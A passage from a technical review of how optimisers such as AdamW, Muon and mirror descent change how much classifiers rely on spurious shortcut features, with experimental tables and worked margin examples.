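| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 12.8 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 | 25.9 |

On the two photo benchmarks, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the tuning favoured Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's learning rate and weight decay from earlier work, but tried two values of each for Adam and selected the models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The margin-control experiments on CelebA showed that tuning can change results by far more than a point or two.

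The two language benchmarks show large differences, but shortcuts may not be the only reason. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, and tried only one learning rate for SGD, which often trains such models poorly. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy over the groups was also 10.7 points lower than Adam's, so the SGD model may have been worse at the task in general. MultiNLI provides stronger evidence that the SGD model relied more on the shortcut, because the average accuracies differed by only 1.6 points while the worst-group accuracies differed by 12.8.

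### The same shortcut on 4 or 196 coordinates

None of these tests varies how widely the shortcut is spread, so they cannot distinguish a general resistance to shortcuts from a preference for spread-out features. Ortega varied only the spread. The task is again to separate the digit 0 from 1 and 2, in images of 14 × 14 pixels. Each input has another 196 coordinates that contain only the shortcut, which agrees with the label in 95% of training examples. The shortcut is spread evenly over k of these coordinates, with the same Euclidean length for every k. At k = 4 it resembles a coloured corner patch, and at k = 196 it resembles a faint tint over the whole image.

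The network has 64 ReLU neurons and fixed output weights. Ortega trained it with five methods, which differ in the optimiser or in how they keep the weights small:

- SGD with an l2 penalty
- Adam with an l2 penalty
- AdamW
- SGD that moves the weights back into an l2 ball after every step
- SGD that moves them back into an l∞ box after every step

The same penalty λ has different effects in different methods, so comparing them at equal λ would mean little. Ortega instead varied the strength of each method's decay or limit and compared the networks at a training loss of 0.10. A classifier that used only the shortcut would have a loss of about 0.20, so all these networks must use the digit to some extent. The table gives their accuracy in the reversed test, averaged over ten runs:

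| Method | Shortcut on 4 coordinates | Shortcut on 196 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with l2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with l2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD in an l2 ball | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| SGD in an l∞ box | 76.4% | 20.8% |

AdamW beats l2-penalised SGD by 29.9 points when the shortcut occupies four coordinates and loses to it by 22.9 points when the shortcut occupies 196. The 95% intervals for both differences are well away from zero. The reversal also appeared on three new samples of digits, with halved and doubled step sizes, and when Ortega also trained the output weights.

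SGD's results are the same in both columns because the rotational equivariance described earlier also holds for reflections. A reflection of the 196 extra coordinates turns the concentrated shortcut into the spread-out one, and the l2 penalty and the projection onto the ball shrink the weights without favouring any direction. In a check with matching starting weights, none of the 3,920 test predictions changed, and the outputs differed only by rounding errors.

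### Why the order reverses

Comparing the l2 ball with the l∞ box isolates the cause of the reversal. Both methods use plain SGD, without running averages or division by past slopes, and differ only in the set they confine the weights to. Switching from the ball to the box produces nearly the same reversal as switching from SGD with an l2 penalty to AdamW.

As in Ortega's linear model, described earlier, the shortcut and the digit share one limit in the ball but have separate limits in the box. In a box of a given size, the limit on a neuron's weight along the shortcut is seven times as high when the shortcut spans 196 coordinates as when it spans four.

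Adam with an l2 penalty is the opposite control. It has Adam's rescaled steps but no box, because its resting points are those of the ordinary l2 penalty. Its difference from SGD changed by only 4.2 points between the two versions of the shortcut, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 14.8. Adam's rescaling of the slopes may still have a modest effect, but the large reversal in this experiment comes from the way AdamW applies weight decay.

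In the linear model, the classifier is more accurate in the reversed test when there is no limit. The best weights are then 0.783 on the core and 0.174 on the shortcut, and accuracy is 99.3%. None of the solutions with a limit exceeds 94.3%.

The trained networks behave in the same way. Without weight decay, AdamW is just Adam, and the spread of the shortcut made almost no difference. Accuracy in the reversed test was 96.2% with the shortcut on four coordinates and 95.7% with it on 196. The spread mattered only under strong decay. With λ = 20, 2,000 times PyTorch's default, the two accuracies were 75.0% and 31.9%.

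Ortega also measured where the order changes, at the same training loss of 0.10:

| Coordinates holding the shortcut | AdamW minus SGD with l2 penalty | Box minus ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +46.4 | +47.5 |
| 4 | +29.9 | +29.3 |
| 9 | +12.0 | +1.8 |
| 16 | +1.5 | −11.7 |
| 25 | −4.2 | −18.3 |
| 49 | −9.8 | −23.7 |
| 196 | −22.9 | −26.3 |

The change happens at far fewer coordinates than a simple comparison of spreads would predict. That comparison would put it at about 69, where the shortcut is as spread out as the difference between the average digits of the two classes. At the actual crossing points, the average component of the neurons' weights along the shortcut is about the same as in the networks trained with SGD. The box keeps this component below SGD's level for smaller k and lets it rise above that level for larger k. This is a correlation at the values of k that Ortega tested, but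 it suggests that the strength of the limit matters as well as the relative spread of the two features.

The spread-out shortcut did not stop the networks from learning the digit. A new classifier trained on the hidden neurons' outputs, with the shortcut absent, recognised the digits with at least 97% accuracy for every method. The main change was in how much weight the network's own output gave to each feature.

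### Where the reversal disappears

The effect depends on how strong and how reliable the shortcut is. The table gives AdamW's accuracy in the reversed test minus that of SGD with an l2 penalty, in points:

| Shortcut | Training loss | On 4 coordinates | On 196 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | +29.9 | −22.9 |
| Half as strong | 0.10 | +13.0 | −44.9 |
| Twice as strong | 0.10 | +29.8 | +1.8 |
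| Right in 90% of examples | 0.10 | +2.3 | −8.8 |
| Right in 90% of examples | 0.16 | +12.2 | −35.8 |
| Right in 80% of examples | 0.10 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Right in 80% of examples | 0.25 | +0.4 | −36.3 |

When the shortcut is less reliable, a network that reaches a loss of 0.10 gains little from it, so the methods hardly differ. At a higher loss, about half that of a classifier using only the shortcut, AdamW is again at a disadvantage on the spread-out version. Its advantage on the concentrated version partly returns when the shortcut is 90% reliable, but does not return at 80%.

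Rotating the whole input makes every coordinate mix the digit and the shortcut. Over five random rotations, the box and the ball gave practically the same accuracy, as expected if both features are equally spread out. AdamW was still 5.8 to 8.4 points better than SGD with an l2 penalty and about 4 points better than Adam with one, so something other than the box must produce this smaller advantage. Ortega treats the finding as exploratory.

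The theorem about AdamW's box does not strictly apply to these runs either, because they use small batches, a positive ε and ReLU units. In 111 of 1,800 runs with weight decay, at least one weight ended up outside the box, by up to 26%.

These results come from one small task in which the shortcut has its own coordinates. In a photograph, the shortcut and the object share pixels, and each layer of a deep network re-encodes its input. The relevant coordinates for AdamW are the weights of each layer, and a background that covers most of the pixels may be concentrated on a few neurons in a later layer. How widely a shortcut is spread across the image is therefore not enough to predict which optimiser would make the classifier rely on it more.

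## Does Muon rely on shortcuts less than SGD?

In small experiments, Muon relies on a shortcut less than SGD does when the shortcut is the strongest pattern in the data, and more when the shortcut is faint. There is also a margin theorem for Muon, but many classifiers can tie for the largest margin, including some that use the shortcut and some that do not.

### How Muon updates the weights

SGD and Adam treat the weights as a list of numbers, whereas Muon works on a whole weight matrix at a time. Muon is based on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ, a sum of separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The pattern's strength is its singular value, an entry of Σ.

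Muon keeps a running average M of the gradients. At each step it decomposes M into UΣVᵀ, drops Σ and updates the weights by

W_new = W − η UVᵀ

Every non-zero singular value of the step is now 1. If M has singular values 3 and 0.1, a gradient step changes the first pattern 30 times as much as the second, while Muon changes both equally. An exact decomposition takes too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations. Theorists mostly study spectral gradient descent, an idealised version that uses an exact decomposition and no running average.

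Muon trains networks quickly, and its use has spread fast. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mentions its use in training the language model DeepSeek-V4.

For a linear classifier with a single row of weights, the spectral norm equals the l2 norm, so spectral descent is the same as normalised gradient descent. The two methods can differ only if the model has hidden layers, the inputs are matrices, or there are more than two classes.

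### The spectral margin

With several classes, the margin is the smallest lead of the correct class's score over any other class's score, for a weight matrix of norm 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that spectral descent on separable data approaches the largest margin in the spectral norm (the matrix's largest singular value). If the step size falls like 1/√t, the gap after t steps is at most of order (log t + n)/√t, where n is the number of examples. The published version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, extends the theorem to methods with momentum, including Muon. For smooth homogeneous networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bias towards KKT points of the corresponding margin problem when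 the learning rate decays.

To see what this norm favours, we can adapt the earlier example with 16 core coordinates by replacing coordinates with singular directions. Let every input be its label times a fixed matrix Z, and let the score be the sum of the products of matching entries of W and the input. Z is the sum of a core feature with 16 singular values of 1/4 and a shortcut with one singular value of 1, in directions perpendicular to the core's.

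Every gradient is a multiple of Z, so spectral descent from zero always moves along Z with its singular values set to 1. Each feature then contributes the sum of its singular values to the score. This sum is 4 for the core and 1 for the shortcut, so the core share is 0.8. Gradient descent keeps the singular values, so each feature contributes the sum of their squares. Both sums are 1, so the core share is 0.5. If the core and the shortcut swap roles, spectral descent has a core share of 0.2.

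Spectral descent therefore treats singular directions as sign descent treats coordinates. It favours a feature that occupies many singular directions, whether that feature is the core or the shortcut. This preference, unlike Adam's, does not change when the inputs are rotated.

### Many classifiers with the same margin

The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value. The smaller ones can often change without affecting the norm or the lowest score, so several classifiers can share the largest margin.

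Suppose each input is a 2 × 2 matrix with the core feature in the top left corner, the shortcut in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Multiplied by their labels, the two training examples have (core, shortcut) values of (1, 0) and (2, 3). With weights of spectral norm 1, the first example can score at most 1, which it does when the core weight is 1. The second example then scores 2 + 3b, where b is the shortcut weight. This score is at least 1 for every b from −1/3 to 1, so all these classifiers have the largest possible margin.

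In the reversed test, the second example scores 2 − 3b, so a classifier labels it correctly only if b is below 2/3. Gradient descent approaches b = 0, because any weight on the shortcut would increase the l2 norm. Under spectral descent from zero, the gradient always pushes both weights up, so they grow equally and b is 1. This classifier fails the reversed test, although others with the same spectral margin pass it.

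Muon might reach different weights from exact spectral descent. When both weights have reached 3, the gradient's singular value for the core feature is about 54,000 times that for the shortcut. Exact spectral descent still moves the two weights equally, but a few Newton–Schulz iterations, as used in Muon, would barely change the shortcut's weight.

Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, work out which classifier spectral descent selects by following each example's share of the loss. Every step on the weights is also a mirror descent step on the shares, as Ji and Telgarsky found for gradient descent. The shares move towards values that minimise the sum of the singular values of the average of the examples, weighted by share. The theorem assumes that there is only one such minimum, that every example has a positive share there, and that the sum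 rises fast enough around it. In the paper's model, described below, the shares then converge to that minimum and the weights converge to a single direction, even if several classifiers tie for the largest margin. The theorem does not cover the two-example problem above, because the second example's share goes to zero.

### One feature at a time, or all together

Spectral descent also learns features in a different order. Dragutinović and colleagues compare it with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network with squared loss, in a theory that builds on earlier work on both methods. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and training starts from tiny weights aligned with the data. A pattern that links inputs to targets with strength s then has its own singular value σ in the network, which develops independently of the others:

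- gradient flow: dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)
- spectral flow: σ = t² until it reaches s

Suppose a network learns two patterns with strengths 4 and 1. Under gradient flow with both singular values starting at 0.001, it has learned only 1.4% of the weaker pattern by the time it has learned 90% of the stronger one. Under spectral flow from zero, both singular values reach 1 at time 1, when the weaker pattern is complete and the stronger one is a quarter complete. The stronger pattern is complete at time 2.

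Both methods end with the same network here, so the order in which they learn patterns matters only if training stops early. Stopping gradient descent early leaves a network that relies almost entirely on the strongest pattern, which helps if that pattern is the core feature and hurts if it is the shortcut.

### A faint pixel and a bright one

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits. They lit one extra pixel in each training image, at a position that encoded the digit, so the shape and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network for ten passes through the data, using the best learning rate they found for each optimiser. One test set contained digits without the extra pixel. Another, a reversed test, lit the pixel at the position for a different digit.

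With the pixel at full intensity, the SGD network ended up following the shape more often than the pixel in the reversed test, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still favoured the shape when trained for 100 passes instead of ten. For both optimisers, a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could identify both the shape and the pixel throughout training. So both networks had learned both features but differed in how much they used each one.

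The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel and recorded the highest accuracy each network reached, at any point in training, on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. This fits the theory if brightness determines which feature is stronger. A faint pixel is then the weaker feature, so SGD learns the shape first, while Muon learns both together. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns it first, so Muon does better by learning both together.

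The ranking of the optimisers also changed with the pixel's brightness when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. At their best, all of these networks classified digits without the pixel almost perfectly, so the researchers compared them on the reversed test. Adam, like Muon, could do worse than SGD.

These comparisons use the best moment in training, and finding it requires test images that lack the shortcut or reverse it. The settings also differed in more than the update rule. The paper lists a weight decay of 0.1 for the matrices that Muon trained but none for SGD, and in Ortega's experiments with AdamW, weight decay strongly affected how much the classifier used the shortcut.

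The theory is also only an analogy for this task. Suppose an image of class i is c·dᵢ + s·pᵢ, where the shapes dᵢ and the pixels pᵢ are all perpendicular and have length 1. For a linear classifier with equally common classes, every singular direction of the gradient mixes shape and pixel in the ratio c to s. Spectral descent sets the singular values to 1, which does not change this ratio, so it has the same core share as gradient descent, c²/(c² + s²). It can rebalance two features only if they lie in different singular directions. In the experiment, real digit shapes overlap and the hidden layers transform them, which may separate them from the pixel.

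### When the shortcut is the dominant pattern

The main evidence in Muon's favour comes from *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a network decides whether a handwritten digit on a red or green background is below 5. The background colour agrees with the label in 99% of the training images. An analysis of the images found that the dominant components correspond to colour and weaker ones to the digit's shape.

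All the optimisers were almost perfectly accurate on images with the usual colour. On images with the opposite colour, Muon and spectral descent were clearly more accurate than the corresponding methods based on normalised gradients or gradient signs, especially early in training. Shampoo, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, had no visible advantage over Adam.

Three further tests compare Muon with ordinary SGD and Adam on the group of examples where each model does worst:

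| Task | Shortcut | Muon compared with SGD | Muon compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks joined to digits | the digit | better throughout | better early, similar later |
| MultiNLI | words such as "not" | better | slightly worse |
| CelebA | gender | better | similar after longer training |

On MultiNLI and CelebA, the researchers tried many learning rates, momentum values and weight decays for every optimiser, and the optimisers reached comparable average accuracy. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for SGD's deficit than it was in the earlier comparison with Adam. The researchers selected the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing which group each validation example belongs to.

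According to the paper, Muon used a single Newton–Schulz iteration per step in these experiments. One iteration only partly equalises the singular values, so the gains may not come from the exact mechanism in the theory. The results on coloured digits are stronger evidence for that mechanism, because spectral descent with an exact decomposition also did well there.

The theory in this paper concerns rare classes, not shortcuts. Each class has its own average input, and these averages are perpendicular. A class's frequency determines the strength of its pattern, so gradient descent learns common classes faster. The table applies the paper's formulas to three classes, for averages of length 1 and noise of variance 0.125. It gives the weight on each class's pattern at time 0.6:

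| Frequency of the class | Gradient flow | Spectral flow | Final value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Spectral flow's greater overall speed explains only part of its advantage here. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that if the rarest class is rare enough, spectral flow also has a lower loss on that class than normalised gradient flow until spectral flow has fitted it. All the methods eventually reach the same weights. In a network trained on photographs, with common classes 20 times as large as rare ones, Muon had about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one pass through the data, compared with less than 10% for the methods based on normalised gradients or signs.

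A rare class is different from a minority example, which belongs to an ordinary class but contradicts the shortcut. Applying results about rare classes to minority examples relies on the finding that shortcuts are often the dominant components of the data. Where shortcuts are dominant, the results agree with those for the bright pixel. A coloured background is more like a bright pixel than a faint one because it covers much of the image.

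If the group of each training example is known, a more direct remedy is to give the minority more weight in the loss. On the coloured digits, normalised SGD with this weighted loss beat Muon with the ordinary loss very early in training. Muon with the weighted loss did better still.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained with Muon were more accurate on corrupted images and text than networks trained with Adam. On corrupted images, they were also more accurate than networks trained with SGD. These tests do not measure reliance on a shortcut, because corruption degrades an input without making a particular feature point to the wrong label.

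### Memorising wrong labels

Braun and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a feature that is private to one example and predicts nothing, whereas the shortcuts discussed so far are shared across examples. Like the private coordinates in the earlier calculation about memorising, such a feature only lets a classifier memorise that example's label, here even if the label is wrong. A new input has a new, random private feature, so there is no correlation with the label to reverse, and the test is whether the private feature outweighs the real signal.

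Each input is a matrix

Xᵢ = yᵢS + λuᵢvᵢᵀ

where S is the signal that all examples share, and uᵢ and vᵢ are random directions of length 1, perpendicular to the signal's. A fixed fraction of the training labels is wrong on average. In the collapsed version, all the private features have the same v, like altered pixels that always lie in one column of an image. In the dispersed version, each has its own v, like altered pixels anywhere in the image.

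In the main simulation, there are 100 examples, 45% of the labels are wrong, the signal has strength 1 and λ is 125. The private directions lie in a space of 100,000 dimensions. Both methods fit every training label after the first step. For these parameters, the leading terms in the theory give the following ratios of the signal's contribution to a new input's score to the typical contribution of its private feature:

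| Private features | Gradient descent, limit | Spectral descent, one step | Spectral descent, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dispersed | 6.4 | 80 | 0.25 |

At a ratio of 2.5, the classifier misclassifies fewer than 1% of new inputs. At 0.25 it misclassifies about 40%, and at 0.02 it is close to guessing. The simulation showed the same pattern. Spectral descent was nearly perfect and gradient descent was close to chance when features were collapsed, but gradient descent was much better when they were dispersed.

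The spectral norm explains the reversal. Collapsed private features add up to a matrix with a single non-zero singular value. Spectral descent reduces that value to 1, the same size as the signal, while gradient descent leaves it 125 times as large as the signal after the first step. Dispersed features occupy 100 singular directions, and memorising 100 examples in separate directions requires no larger a spectral norm than memorising one.

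One spectral step nevertheless works very well on dispersed features, because it gives the signal the same weight as each private feature. Further training makes these weights unequal. At first, correctly labelled examples make up 55% of the loss and push the signal's weight up. As that weight grows, the loss on these examples falls and the loss on the wrongly labelled examples rises. If all private features are exactly perpendicular, the two groups' effects on the signal's weight cancel when it reaches ½ log(55/45), or 0.10. The weights on the private features keep growing, so the signal's share of the score goes to zero.

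Random directions are not exactly perpendicular, and Braun and colleagues prove that the slight overlaps between these directions preserve a small signal in the limit. That signal is enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of examples, but the result in the limit is still worse than after the first step. Gradient descent does not decline this way in this simulation, since its ratio is also about 6.4 after one step.

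Gradient descent outperforms spectral descent on dispersed features only for a certain range of λ. If the private features are strong enough, gradient descent's accuracy falls to chance, and spectral descent does better in the dispersed version too.

These results also matter for shared shortcuts, because a classifier that uses one has to memorise the minority examples that contradict it. If the features unique to those examples are spread across many singular directions, memorising them adds little to the spectral norm, and spectral descent should rely on the shared shortcut more. Braun and colleagues do not test this case.

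Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon favoured separate solutions over a common rule in a small transformer. The model was trained to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, the version trained with SGD continued the sequences nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the version trained with Muon did poorly. But neither optimiser learned the rule when the model used the cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or added feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models.

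## Can a potential be chosen so that the shortcut is avoided?

A potential can be chosen to avoid the shortcut if the person training the classifier knows which inputs carry it. Without that knowledge, no single potential works on every task, because two tasks can have identical training data and differ only in which feature is the shortcut.

### Making the shortcut's weight more expensive

Take again the core feature of size 1/4 on each of 16 coordinates and the shortcut of size 1 on one further coordinate. Both features have Euclidean length 1, so gradient descent gives a core share of 1/2. Now use a quadratic potential, one of the standard kinds that Gunasekar and colleagues list, and make the shortcut's weight ten times as expensive:

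φ(w) = ½(w₁² + … + w₁₆²) + ½ · 10 · w₁₇²

The converted weights are (w₁, …, w₁₆, 10w₁₇), and mirror flow from zero makes them equal to τz. Each core weight is therefore τ/4 and the shortcut weight is τ/10. The 16 core coordinates together contribute τ to the score and the shortcut contributes τ/10, so

core share = 1 / (1 + 1/10) = 10/11

In the reversed test the score is 9/11 of its training value, and the classifier labels every example correctly.

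Gradient descent gives the same classifier if someone divides the shortcut's input by √10 before training. The input then has size 1/√10, its weight is τ/√10, and their product is again τ/10.

The same idea works when the training set contains minority examples. For the four photographs, suppose the potential penalises the background weight d times as heavily as the shape weight. When d is above 3, only the cow on grass and its mirror-image camel are support vectors, and the direction is (1, 2/d). The core share for the cow on grass is then d/(d + 4). With d = 10 this is 5/7, compared with 3/7 under gradient descent. The classifier passes the reversed test for any d above 4.

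For the potentials (1/p)Σ dⱼ|wⱼ|^p, multiplying the shortcut's coefficient dⱼ by 10 divides the shortcut's contribution by 10^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example with 16 core coordinates, this raises the core share from 0.2 to 0.96 at p = 1.5, and from 0.67 to 0.86 at p = 3.

With the hyperbolic entropy, we can instead give the shortcut a smaller λ, which makes its weight change more slowly near zero. If λ is 1 for the core and 0.0001 for the shortcut, the core share is 0.98 at a loss of 0.112 per example and stays above one half until the loss reaches about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In the limit the classifier still uses only the shortcut, but an ordinary training run would stop long before that.

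Each of these methods requires knowing where the shortcut is. Someone who knows this could also delete the input, which corresponds to an infinite penalty. A finite penalty is therefore useful mainly when the input also carries information worth keeping.

For a single neuron, Boffi and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new data that shows how knowledge of the target helps in general. One term is proportional to the square root of the potential's value at the true weights, so with noise and curvature held equal, the best potential is small at those weights. The bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not limit the error from a shortcut that later fails.

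### Two worlds with the same training data

Two worlds could have the same training examples. In world A the 16 spread-out coordinates still predict the label after training, and in world B the single coordinate does. The same potential, starting weights and random seed produce the same classifier in both.

An algorithm that learns only from the examples and their labels cannot pass the reversed test in both worlds, as the earlier exchange of roles showed. The classifier's core shares in the two worlds add up to 1, so the potential that gave a core share of 10/11 in world A gives 1/11 in world B.

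Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a version with noisy features. The training data come from two sources in equal parts, and the table shows how often each feature agrees with the label:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A, first source | 75% | 80% |
| World A, second source | 75% | 90% |
| World B, first source | 80% | 85% |
| World B, second source | 70% | 85% |

In world A, feature 1 is the core feature, because its relation to the label is stable, and feature 2 is the shortcut. In world B the roles are reversed. In the pooled data from either world, feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature 2 does so 85% of the time, and each combination of features and label is as common in one world as in the other. Lin and colleagues also prove that whenever pooled data contain a shortcut, a different division into core and shortcut features could have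 generated the same data.

The experiment used two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In the first, the label follows the digit's shape, with some noise, and colour is the shortcut. In the second, the label follows the colour, and shape is the shortcut. In the test sets, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the core | Test accuracy, colour is the core |
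|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, sources known | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Learning from failure gives more weight to examples that a first, biased model gets wrong. Environment inference infers the sources from an ordinary model's errors. Invariant risk minimisation selects features on which the same classifier is best in every source, and here the researchers supplied the source of each example. Invariant risk minimisation is the only method besides training on the core alone that does well on both datasets.

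### Do shortcuts have traits in common?

The two worlds need not be equally common. If most real shortcuts were concentrated on a few coordinates and most core features were spread out, a potential with a high p would usually favour the core features. How often this choice avoided the shortcut would depend on what fraction of tasks fit that description.

Environment inference relies on an assumption of this kind. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts with a model trained in the ordinary way and divides the examples into groups so that the relation between this model's features and the label differs as much as possible between groups. It then trains a second model to find features that work equally well in every group. The paper proves that this division is the most useful one possible if the first model relies only on the shortcut. If the first model uses both the shortcut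 and the core feature, as on Waterbirds, the method can still help but has no such guarantee. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, when colour was the core feature, the first model relied mostly on it, and the method removed the wrong feature.

The evidence for any one trait that a potential could use is mixed:

- **Concentration.** In photographs of skin lesions the shortcut can be a patch beside the lesion, which takes up a small area. In Waterbirds it is the background, which surrounds the bird. AdamW's advantage over SGD turned into a disadvantage when the same shortcut went from 4 coordinates to 196.
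- **Strength.** The coloured background in the Muon experiments was a dominant pattern in the images. The extra pixel in the other digit experiment could be weak or strong, and the ranking of the optimisers changed with its brightness.
- **Simplicity.** Many test datasets pair a simple shortcut with a complicated core because their designers wanted to study exactly that case. Simple features are often the right ones, though. The colour of a tomato is a good guide to whether it is ripe.
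- **Reliability.** One might trust whichever feature has no exceptions in training. The argument for margin-control losses, which push all scores towards the same value, assumes a core feature of this kind. In the coloured digits with shape as the core, the shortcut was the more reliable feature.

In a deep network, a feature's spread over the image may also differ from its spread over the later layers. To justify relying on a potential to avoid shortcuts, researchers would have to choose it using one collection of shortcut tasks and show that it also helps on tasks outside that collection.

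### Mirror descent on image benchmarks

Researchers have trained deep networks with several potentials, and the choice changes the result. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) extends the theorem for regression to nonlinear models. If training starts close enough to a perfect fit, mirror descent converges to a perfect fit that is approximately the closest to the starting weights in the potential's Bregman divergence.

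They checked this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with potentials based on four norms, training each network until it made no errors on the training set. The table shows one comparison in which all four runs began at the same weights. Each row measures the distance from the start in a different divergence:

| Divergence | l1 potential | l2 (SGD) | l3 potential | l10 potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
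| l1 | 141 | 9,190 | 41,000 | 234,000 |
| l2 | 3,150 | 562 | 1,240 | 6,890 |
| l3 | 43,100 | 107 | 53.5 | 185 |
| l10 | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 972 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

In every row, the run with the matching potential moved the least. The l1 potential left many of the 11 million weights near zero, while the l10 potential left almost none there. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had the highest test accuracy with the l10 potential and the lowest with the l1 potential, and this held across eight random starts.

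Sun and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the potentials (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p, five times each, and two of them once on ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | p = 1.1 | p = 2 (SGD) | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 88.19% | 90.15% | 90.85% | 88.78% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.63% | 93.90% | 94.01% | 93.55% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 91.16% | 91.97% | 93.23% | 92.60% |
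| RegNetX-200MF, CIFAR-10 | 91.21% | 92.75% | 94.07% | 92.97% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 64.08% | 66.76% | 67.67% | 65.10% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 63.41% | 67.91% | 69.74% | 62.32% |

The potential with p = 3 came first in every row. Its lead over SGD was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but more than a point for MobileNet and RegNet. The ImageNet networks only reached a training accuracy in the mid-70s, so the theorems about separable data don't apply to them. Training took about 10% longer than with SGD.

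The two papers report conflicting results for p = 10, which was the best choice for ResNet-18 in one and worse than SGD in the other. Sun and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used a small fixed learning rate and many more passes through the data. Their own experiments used the same settings for every p, so part of each difference may reflect how well the learning rate suited that p.

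None of these experiments tested for shortcuts, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. A potential could raise accuracy on such images by making the network rely more on the shortcut, much as the pneumonia networks did better on new images from their own hospitals.

No published study appears to have tested mirror-descent potentials on Waterbirds, CelebA or a similar shortcut benchmark. The nearest evidence is a comparison of Adam with SGD by Vasudeva and colleagues. They report significantly better worst-group accuracy with Adam across their benchmarks, although the average gains on Waterbirds and CelebA were only 1.5 and 0.6 points. A direct test would train the same network with several values of p, tune each equally, and compare worst-group accuracy at equal training loss. If the researchers also chose p by worst-group accuracy, they would be using group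 labels, and the gain would no longer come from the potential alone.

### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it finds

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they reach as well as for speed. In their first example, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a digit task one after another, and it forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Training with Shampoo also produced an internal representation that occupied fewer dimensions.

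Their second example, sparsity, amounts to choosing a potential. They propose multiplying the slope for each weight θ by |θ|^β, so that small weights hardly move. In mirror flow this factor is 1 divided by the potential's curvature, so the curvature is |θ|^(−β). When β is between 0 and 1, integrating the curvature twice gives a multiple of |θ|^(2−β), so the method is mirror flow with the lp potential for p = 2 − β. For example, β = 0.5 corresponds to p = 1.5. When β is above 1, the converted weights stay finite however large the weights become, as in diagonal networks with more than two layers, and the starting point keeps its influence.

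Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that changing the architecture could achieve the same thing. They reply that people who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture but can still change the optimiser. They also consider the objection that engineers should let the data decide instead of building in preferences by hand. They answer that every optimiser already favours some solutions over others, so it is better to understand this bias and choose it deliberately.

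These two examples make a good case for choosing potentials, but neither involves a shortcut, and shortcuts are harder to avoid this way. An engineer can see from the weights whether a solution is sparse, and can measure forgetting by testing on the earlier tasks. But whether a feature is a shortcut depends on whether it still predicts the label after training, and the engineer can't tell that from the weights or the training data.

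### Giving the minority more weight

A common remedy outside the optimiser is to multiply the loss of each minority example by a factor ω. To do this one must know which examples are in the minority, and on separable data the effect fades. With the exponential loss,

ω e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log ω))

so the factor acts like a fixed reduction of the example's score. As the scores grow, a fixed reduction matters less and less.

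The four photographs show how slowly this can happen. Give the cow on sand and its mirror-image camel the weight ω. Once the influence of the starting point has faded, gradient flow keeps the score of the cow on sand above that of the cow on grass by log(9ω/4). If s is the score of the cow on grass, its core share is

3/7 + 2 log(9ω/4) / (7s)

| Weight ω | Core share when the cow on grass has a loss of 10⁻⁴ | At a loss of 10⁻⁸ | Limit |
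|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.441 | 0.429 |
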